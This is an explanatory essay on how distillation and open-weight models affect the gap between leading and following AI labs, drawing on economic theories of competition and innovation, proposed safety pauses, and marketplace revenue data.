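- The lab gathers prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher.
- It discards wrong or poor answers.
- It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning.
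- It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Prominent public datasets for this kind of training grew from about 10 million tokens in 2023 to about 10 billion in 2025, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*.

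A student model can learn far more from a teacher's reasoning than from its final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B on the written reasoning of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the student scored 3% after training on only questions and answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, its score rose only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text. Leading labs often hide their models' full reasoning, which makes distillation harder, but Lambert says followers have found ways to extract it.

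### How much compute distillation saves

The Swiss Apertus project used the original technique, training small models on all the teacher's probabilities. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that these models took two to ten times less compute to train than comparable models from other developers. A lab trying to catch up with the frontier has a harder task, because Apertus had its own teacher, and its students were all smaller and aimed for less than the teacher's level.

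DeepSeek's experiments show how much of R1's ability carries over to models of different sizes trained on its outputs. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, and tested them on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a science test.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
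| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 47% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would get 25% of the questions right. Ho infers that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and at least 100-fold on MATH. A lab that reports only its best benchmark could therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

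*Scale or Reason?* (2025) also found that the benefit depends on the task. It tested whether compute is better spent on distilling reasoning into a model or on training a larger model without it. Distillation consistently helped on open-ended tasks but not on multiple-choice ones, and it was competitive with a larger model only from about 7 billion parameters upward. That may partly explain why the small Qwen students did so much better on MATH than on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

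There is less evidence on how much distillation saves across many skills. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but GPT-5 mini scores almost six points lower on the ECI, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. The saving is in tokens in the first case and parameters in the second, and neither converts neatly into compute. Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold.

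If a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, distillation that makes the follower's training four times as productive would cut the gap from tenfold to 2.5-fold. But leaders also distill, by training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones and using unreleased models to generate training data. If that makes the leader's training 1.5 times as productive, the remaining gap is 10 × 1.5 / 4, or 3.75-fold. Distillation also does little for the experiments needed to find new methods, where the follower is still ten times behind. Both productivity gains are assumptions, but to close the whole gap, the follower would need a much larger gain than the broad evidence supports.

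A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it was distilled from. Lambert recalls that one of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models outperformed the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A lab that is behind could in principle do the same with a rival's model. But the leader usually has a newer model by then, and Lambert thinks overtaking this way is unlikely.

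### Does distillation explain the followers' progress?

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory calls this distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also believe it lets Chinese companies keep closing the gap without spending heavily on research and compute, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

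A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The best public evidence on the scale of distillation comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba over about six weeks in spring 2026. It also attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

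In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates how much training data some of these exchanges produced. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion, so Lambert thinks the Claude data could have meaningfully improved both companies' models. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. But volume is a crude measure of the data's value, because outputs from some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse, and finding a mixture that helps takes research.

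Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, mainly because of the growth of reinforcement learning. For much of that stage, the model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process. It helps most when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where its model is weak and American models are far ahead. Distillation's share of a model's final ability shrinks as reinforcement learning contributes more. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that outputs from frontier models help a lab get started on reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

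The two sides also disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to affect K3. Fable 5 went on sale five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, which is too little time to pre-train a large model but might be enough to add some fine-tuning data. Labs can quickly switch to distilling a new model. SCSP reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude release within a day. So Moonshot may have used Fable 5 without gaining much from it, and could have learned more from older American models.

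Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute because, as SCSP acknowledges, a narrowing gap looks the same whether it comes from distillation or from a lab's own engineering. To measure distillation's effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American data, and no Chinese lab has published such a comparison. The exchange counts show that several companies valued Claude's outputs, but not that those outputs mattered more than the companies' other work. Just Security's claim that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone is more modest than the agencies' claim, and Lambert could accept it.

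A sudden loss of access to American models would better test how much other labs depend on distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, expects distilled models' abilities to hold up less well as American companies get better at detecting distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

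### When the leaders learn from open models

Leading labs also adopt methods from followers, which is the most direct way open work could speed up frontier progress. DeepSeek has published two well-known examples. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the data a model stores about earlier text, so running the model takes less memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) lets reinforcement learning use less computation by removing the second model that older methods needed to estimate how good an answer should be. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average.

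Leading labs follow the published literature and can freely adopt such methods. Ho cites MLA and GRPO as signs of good research taste, but he doesn't show that any leading lab uses them. Closed labs reveal little about their training methods, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a closed model uses a particular idea.

Ideas are easier to trace between open models. In late 2024, academic researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a way of processing long texts with less compute. By mid-2026, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's latest Qwen models used related designs, and Nvidia's Nemotron models combined similar ideas. An academic idea had reached models close to the frontier in less than two years. This is good evidence that open publication speeds up the followers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gained anything.

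Prominent American developers have also been building products on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, a new American lab, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Neither case involves a leading lab's best model. Ho has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but he offers no evidence. A leading lab usually has little to gain from training on a weaker model's output, although Lambert says the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model.

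How much a follower's published method speeds up the leaders depends on how soon they would have found it themselves. Suppose a leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about the recent growth rate of new AI capacity. A published method that makes training 25% more efficient is equivalent to about three months of that growth. If the leader would have found the method within a few months anyway, the gain is brief. To raise the frontier's pace for years, followers would have to keep publishing useful methods that the leaders had missed.

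Published methods can speed up the frontier without helping followers close the gap, since a gain that everyone shares leaves the ratio of compute unchanged. A method that works better at larger scale would widen the gap in effective compute. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller labs such as Mistral AI in France, but many leave universities for the leading labs.

### What could widen the gap

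Chinese labs' access to chips may fall further behind. One of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach about 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

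China trails the United States by less in data-center capacity than in advanced chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of this memory, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese chips also come with buggy and poorly documented software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

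These figures overstate the gap between individual labs, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, rent cloud computing power and smuggle some hardware. In April 2026, Ho guessed that the overall compute gap had not changed much, though the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. He thought the overall gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and was harder to predict after that.

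A popular model can leave a lab with less compute for research. Lambert points out that Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve than American ones, so they could use more of their chips for training. After K3 came out, demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. A lab in that position must find more chips, turn customers away or train less.

Leading labs could also withhold their best models from most customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Followers could then still distill the older models, but not the newest one. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon stop selling general access, because customers depend on it and rivals would take the business. Followers can also distill strong open-weight models.

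Finally, leaders may speed up their research by using their own AI to write code, run experiments and analyze results. Followers can do the same, including with any public models they have access to. But the leaders' staff can use new models months before release, and the leaders have the compute to run far more copies. In April 2026, Ho judged that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and he expected that to change within a few years. The leaders could then pull further ahead even if followers still had a tenth as much compute as they did.

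## Does competition from cheap models raise or lower investment at the frontier?

Followers affect the pace of the frontier mainly by changing how much the leaders spend on the next model. Economists have argued since at least the 1940s about whether competition makes firms do more research or less. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) describe theories on both sides and mixed evidence. The theories disagree because they start from different assumptions about how easily rivals can copy and what a firm loses if it doesn't innovate.

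### Research that others can copy

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) makes the classic case for expecting less research. Research produces information, which is expensive to discover and very cheap to pass on. An inventor who sells it without legal protection soon loses control of it, because any buyer can reproduce it. Patents help only in part, because using an invention reveals something about how it works, and employees take what they know to their next job. Economists call an inventor's ability to keep the value of an invention appropriability. When appropriability is low, less research is worth paying for. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are mostly useful for further research.

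Leading AI labs are better protected than Arrow's inventor because they keep their weights secret, but rivals still get some of what they learn through distillation and from employees who change jobs. Labs also turn to governments for protection. In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In Arrow's terms, the company wanted the state to help it capture more of the returns from its research.

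Joseph Schumpeter had made a related argument in 1943. As Griffith and Van Reenen explain it, competition reduces the profit from an invention, and if rivals could copy the invention instantly, there would be none. Schumpeter added that firms with thin profits have less of their own money to spend on research.

That second point matters only if outside money is hard to get, and leading labs have had plenty of it. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a public share offering in November 2026, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A lab with that much cash can pay for its next model even if the current one earns little. The first point still applies, because shareholders expect profits eventually.

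### What a lead is worth

A shorter lead could reduce spending, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model earns $1.5 billion a month after running costs, but only until a rival matches it. An eight-month lead brings in $12 billion, so the lab can spend up to that much on developing the model without losing money. A four-month lead brings in only $6 billion, so a $10 billion project that would have been profitable with the longer lead would lose money.

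In practice, revenue would not vanish on the day a rival caught up. Some customers have built their software around one model or trust its supplier, and others don't follow the rankings. Suppose instead that the model stays on sale for 12 months and keeps a share k of its monthly earnings after rivals match it. If the lead lasts L months:

supported cost = $1.5 billion × [L + k × (12 − L)]

| Earnings kept after rivals catch up (k) | Eight-month lead | Four-month lead | Reduction |
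|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 billion | $6 billion | 50% |
| Half | $15 billion | $12 billion | 20% |
| 80% | $16.8 billion | $15.6 billion | 7% |

Halving the lead hardly matters if customers are loyal enough.

Who catches up first also matters. If another closed lab matches the leader after two months, the lead is already over when an open-weight model arrives two months later. The open-weight model can still push prices closer to running costs than a closed rival would. The followers' effect on the leader's budget is therefore only the fall in earnings they add to the one other leading labs have already caused.

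Lower profits could reduce the number of leading labs as well as what each one spends. Griffith and Van Reenen describe models in which every firm pays a fixed cost to enter a market. In these models, when customers come to see the products as interchangeable, prices fall, fewer firms can recover that cost, and total research declines. For AI, the fixed cost is roughly the cost of developing a frontier model. But if one of three leading labs gave up, the other two might spend more, since they would split its customers between them.

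### Why a close rival can increase spending

The example above counts all of the new model's earnings as a gain. But a leading lab already sells a model, and the new one takes customers from it. Arrow also made the general point. If a monopolist earns P before an invention and P′ after it, it gains only P′ − P, while an outsider with no existing earnings to replace gains the full P′. Economists now call this the replacement effect, and it gives a secure monopolist less reason to invent than an outsider has.

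The replacement effect can reverse the earlier result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's current model earns $1.5 billion a month while it is unmatched and $0.5 billion a month after rivals catch up. A new model would earn $2 billion a month until rivals matched it.

- If followers are eight months behind and the current model has only just come out, replacing it adds $0.5 billion a month, or $4 billion over eight months.
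- If followers have already matched the current model and will need four months to match the new one, replacing it adds $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over four months.

The shorter lag now supports more spending, because the lab has less to lose by replacing its old model. But if the old model still earned more than $1 billion a month after rivals matched it, the shorter lag would again support less spending. Loyal customers therefore weaken both effects, because they protect the budget for a new model but also make it less urgent.

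Arrow assumed that a monopolist faces no possible entrants. He considered a temporary lead that others can challenge to be closer to competition than to monopoly, and the leading AI labs' position fits that description well.

### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined the two effects in one model. Each industry has two firms, which improve their technology in steps and are either level or one step apart. Competition lowers the profit that level firms can make, so each has more to gain by getting ahead. But competition also makes catching up less rewarding for a firm that is behind, so that firm does less research. Aghion and colleagues call the first the escape-competition effect and the second the Schumpeterian effect.

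The balance depends on how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms are in no hurry to innovate and stay level for a long time, so more competition speeds up research in most industries. When competition is fierce, firms quickly break away from each other and those left behind have little reason to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition slows research. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

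The model gives a formula for each firm's rate of innovation:

level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

follower: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

Here π is the leader's profit as a share of industry sales. Δ measures competition and runs from 0.5, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they don't collude at all. The term h is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, without doing any research. For AI, h represents part of the effect of open publication and distillation.

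These formulas treat competition and copying separately, so we can vary the speed of copying while holding competition fixed. The table assumes that a leader keeps half of industry sales as profit and that level firms don't collude. The frontier moves up a step whenever one of two level firms innovates.

| Average time to copy the leader without research | Research spending, share of sales | Frontier steps per period |
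|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 21% | 0.36 |
| 2 periods | 14% | 0.43 |
| 1 period | 10% | 0.46 |
| Half a period | 5% | 0.38 |

Faster copying reduces research spending in every row. The frontier still moves faster at first, because the firms are level more often and level firms are the ones that push it forward. Once copying becomes very fast, the drop in spending outweighs this effect and the frontier slows. If the leader's profit is held fixed, more competition always slows the frontier when copying takes ten periods and always speeds it up when copying takes two. We have no good way to convert these periods into months for AI labs, so we can't use the table to work out which row they are in.

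Aghion and colleagues tested the inverted U on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to heavily cited ones, and took lower profit margins to mean more competition. Patenting peaked where margins averaged about 5% of sales, close to the sample median. Because innovation can also affect competition, they also used events that changed competition for other reasons, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and still found an inverted U. The curve was higher and steeper in industries whose firms had similar technology. It had the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

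This model only partly fits AI labs. The leading labs are nearly level with each other, which is where the escape-competition effect should be strongest. But in the model, a firm that is one step ahead stops doing research, because if it advanced, the follower would automatically copy its previous technology and stay one step behind. Real leaders keep going, as Anthropic did when it followed its record-setting Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months. The table above leaves out what leaders do while they are ahead, so it probably makes copying look better than it is.

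The British measure of competition would also be misleading for AI. A lab that loses money because it invests ahead of its sales would appear to face extreme competition, whatever its rivals were doing.

The theory also predicts that fierce competition will discourage followers, because they have less to gain from catching up. If so, the leaders would face pressure mostly from each other. But Chinese labs have kept spending to catch up, so they either expect to profit from it or have other reasons.

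### Spending to keep rivals out

A leader may also invest to stop a rival from entering its market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out this idea, known as pre-emption, in 1982. Suppose an incumbent earns $10 billion as a monopolist, and two competing firms would earn $4 billion each. A single patented invention would let a newcomer in. The patent is worth $4 billion to the newcomer and $6 billion to the incumbent, which would lose that much profit if it had to share the market. The incumbent will outbid the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together, which is nearly always.

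*Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* summarizes the thesis that a monopolist that is inefficient at research may still outspend more efficient rivals. If the same holds for AI, cheap and efficient followers would cause the leaders to spend more.

But the result depends on research being predictable. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in this kind of race even a tiny advantage lets the leader keep its rival out. In other models, a firm's past research doesn't help it make the next discovery, so nobody can pull ahead and pre-emption is impossible. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) found that when success is uncertain, the incumbent gets the patent less than half the time. Frontier research lies somewhere between these extremes, because compute and experience help,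 but a very large training run can still disappoint, as GPT-4.5's did.

A more basic difference is that an AI lab, unlike Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent, can't shut out rivals by being first. OpenAI built the first reasoning model, but it held no patent that stopped DeepSeek from building another. There are also several leading labs, so one that paid to keep out a newcomer would protect its rivals' profits as well as its own. Pre-emption makes more sense for things that only one lab can have, such as a scarce supply of chips or a particular researcher.

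Some evidence suggests that inventions are worth more to dominant firms. Griffith and Van Reenen describe their earlier work with Richard Blundell on British companies, in which an innovation raised a company's stock-market value by more if the company already had a large market share. Pre-emption would explain that. But in the same research, industries produced more innovations after they became more open to imports or less concentrated, so the findings don't support protecting leaders from competition.

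### The Jevons paradox

Cheap models could also give the leaders more to spend by expanding the market. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, and he argued that using fuel more efficiently increases consumption. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* recounts how the idea returned in 2025, after DeepSeek's low costs caused a sharp fall in technology shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded with a post citing the Jevons paradox and predicting that AI use would "skyrocket" as it became cheaper.

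Whether that increases spending depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant, use changes in proportion to price to the power −e. Spending is price times use, so it changes in proportion to price to the power 1 − e. When the price falls tenfold:

| Elasticity (e) | Use rises to | Spending changes to |
|---|---|---|
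| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% of its old level |
| 1 | 10 times as much | no change |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times its old level |

The last column also applies to computing power if the price fell because each chip can do ten times as much work. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers want 32 times as many answers and each answer needs a tenth of the chip time, so they need 3.2 times as many chips, the same effect Jevons described for coal.

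An elasticity above 1 helps companies that sell chips, but it may not help the labs that train frontier models. Suppose a lab sells a batch of answers for $10 and spends $0.90 on running the model, which leaves $9.10 for research and profit. Competition then forces the price down to $1, while the running cost per batch stays the same. At an elasticity of 1.5, the lab sells about 32 batches for a total of $31.60, more than triple its earlier revenue. But running the model now costs about $28.50, which leaves about $3.20 for research and profit, almost two-thirds less than before.

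If the running cost had fallen tenfold along with the price, the lab would have had about $29 left. Price cuts can therefore fund more training if they come from better efficiency, but may not if they come from thinner margins, which a close follower tends to cause.

The example also assumes that the lab keeps all its customers. If total spending rises 3.2-fold, the lab must keep more than about a third of the market for its revenue to grow. The rest of the spending may go to companies that host open-weight models and don't have to pay for developing the next frontier model.

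The Kent Clark Center doubts that demand for AI is elastic enough for the Jevons paradox to hold, and adds that technology companies' share prices reflect expectations of near-monopoly profits. The concern about profits is more serious for frontier training, because profits can shrink even when the paradox holds. Whether demand is elastic enough is an empirical question, and the answer may change. Demand could be very elastic while cheap models open up new uses, and much less so once most of those uses exist.

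### Reasons to spend that don't depend on the next model's profits

In all these theories, firms do research to profit from their inventions, but some funders of frontier AI have other reasons.

One motive is the hope of a decisive lead. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might grow until nobody else could catch up, and the first lab or country to get there would gain far more than a few months of sales. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Someone who expects a small lead to grow this way would spend well beyond the $6 billion in the first example to protect a four-month lead, and would spend more if a rival came closer.

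Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a small lead is worth so much. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginally better model would become military dominance, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics would suddenly count for so little. These are good questions, but the people who control the money only need to believe a lead would be decisive to keep investing.

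Governments can also pay. Arrow concluded that society would get enough research only if the state, or some other body that doesn't depend on profit, funded it. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of RAND, an American research organization, described this happening with military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and competed for a production contract. By the time a new aircraft or missile cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion to develop, no company seemed able to take that risk, and the government covered the costs. A lab whose costs are covered by the government can keep going however short its lead is.

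State money won't necessarily go to the frontier, though. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments will prefer open-weight models for national security, because no supplier can withdraw a model whose weights the government holds. That would give governments a reason to fund labs behind the frontier.

Companies that sell chips or cloud computing have a more direct interest in high spending. Grogan describes a circular flow of money, in which a cloud company invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on computing power from the same company. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which buys Amazon's chips and uses Amazon as its main cloud provider. By February 2026 Amazon's stake was reportedly worth $60.6 billion. A cloud company has less reason than an ordinary investor to press a lab to economize on computing power, because it earns money when the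 lab buys more.

Suppose a cloud company makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. If it invests $1 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on the company's cloud services, the net cost is $700 million, and the company still owns a share of the lab. It can therefore accept a shorter lead over competing models than an investor that only sells the model's answers. It also profits when customers run someone else's open-weight model on its machines, so cheap followers threaten it less.

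Grogan thinks the circle is breaking because open models have reached the frontier and training large models no longer gives a lasting advantage. But open-weight models were still months behind the frontier in late 2026. Grogan also argues that cloud companies gain from high spending whether or not the model keeps its lead. If so, cheap competing models alone should not stop them from spending. The circle still needs new money from outside to keep growing, and that depends on what investors expect.

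### Why a short lag discourages pauses

A lab that slows down to make its models safer gives up part of its lead, and the same delay takes a larger share of a short lead than of a long one. In the first example, suppose a lab holds back a finished model for two to three months while its rivals carry on. It loses $3 billion to $4.5 billion, out of the $12 billion it would have earned with an eight-month lead or the $6 billion it would have earned with a four-month lead.

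Amodei proposed a wait of about this length in November 2026, in an outline for legislation. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later models. A government agency could make the period much longer. The company could still sell the new model during the wait, so it would lose research time more than sales. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal and estimates its effects.

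A wait of 60 to 90 days is long compared with the gaps between labs. It is longer than the recent average of 51 days between frontier releases, and it would use up between a third and three-quarters of the four-to-six-month lead over open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lab that waited alone could easily fall behind another leading lab, and perhaps behind an open-weight model on some tests.

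A rule that binds every leading lab avoids much of this problem, because the labs all lose the same amount of time. In his September essay, Amodei argued that coordination would let companies work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead, and that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

But an American law would not bind Chinese labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. On this view, even if all American labs slowed down together, their lead over Chinese labs would limit how long they could do so.

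Estimates by Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggest that the proposed wait could use up most of that lead. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. His central estimate is that it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, though both figures are very uncertain. The second delay is about as long as the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Chinese labs would probably gain less ground than that, because they learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly.

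Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks it would take many years to make the risks very small, and since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its CEO, Amodei, said six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

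These steps seem to delay the company by less time than they last. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continued while the training run waited. If Anthropic applies the 14-day wait to every new model, the delay is longer, at about two weeks for automated AI research and four for white-collar work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be left before AI reaches a critical level, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

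A lab might avoid a long wait for reasons other than profit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is in the lead, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A lab that cares about safety can therefore see its lead as worth protecting, and a long wait becomes harder to justify as followers get closer, because the lab might lose the lead.

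## Have open-weight models taken revenue from the leading labs?

In April 2026, open-weight models processed almost half of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but accounted for only about 15% of spending there. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in August 2026. Open-weight models have probably taken some sales from the leading labs, but the market has grown so fast that the loss is hard to see.

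### Many tokens, little money

OpenRouter sells software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, so they can switch models by editing a few characters of code. It publishes each model's price and token count, which researchers multiply to estimate revenue.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tracked daily tokens and prices on the OpenRouter marketplace from May to September 2025. When several companies offered the same model, they used the lowest price. Open-weight models processed 21% of the tokens but earned only 4% of the revenue, because their average price was about a sixth of the closed models'. In the week of September 14, Anthropic earned $2.7 million on OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning open-weight developer, earned $76,000.

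Benchmark scores don't explain why customers used the cheaper open-weight models so little. Weighted by use, the open-weight models scored 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a science test, and some scored higher than closed models that cost more. For example, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens rather than $2.00.

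Nagle and Yue compared the use of 82 to 264 models from July 2025, depending on which benchmarks they included. After they adjusted for price and benchmark scores, open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they let the effect of benchmark scores on use differ between open-weight and closed models.

They also estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open-weight models. For each closed model, they looked for an open-weight model that scored higher and cost less, and assumed that all of the closed model's use moved to it. Spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%. Applied to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, the saving would be $24.8 billion a year.

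The estimate assumes that benchmark scores capture everything customers want. Open-weight models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, so some of the apparent savings would probably have come with worse results. Nagle and Yue treat the figure as the value customers place on things the data don't include, such as reliability or a trusted supplier. Customers could also have saved some of the money by moving to newer closed models.

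A less prominent calculation in the same study is a better measure of lost revenue. Nagle and Yue supposed that open-weight models didn't exist and that their users moved to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as high. Those users' spending would have risen by an amount equal to 1.0% to 3.5% of all revenue on OpenRouter. They were already spending 4%, so closed developers were missing out on roughly 5% to 8% of the platform's revenue in mid-2025.

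### How customers respond to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter data until December 2025 and company-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It reports that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores. The open-weight share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

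Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that at least one popular coding app offered for free. Open-weight models were therefore losing customers to a low-priced closed competitor, so a rise in the closed share doesn't always mean customers are paying for frontier models.

These shares are approximate. The same paper's introduction says the open-weight share stayed below 30%, and Nagle and Yue also found a share of no more than 30% in a period that included August. The studies may differ in how they classify models or count free versions.

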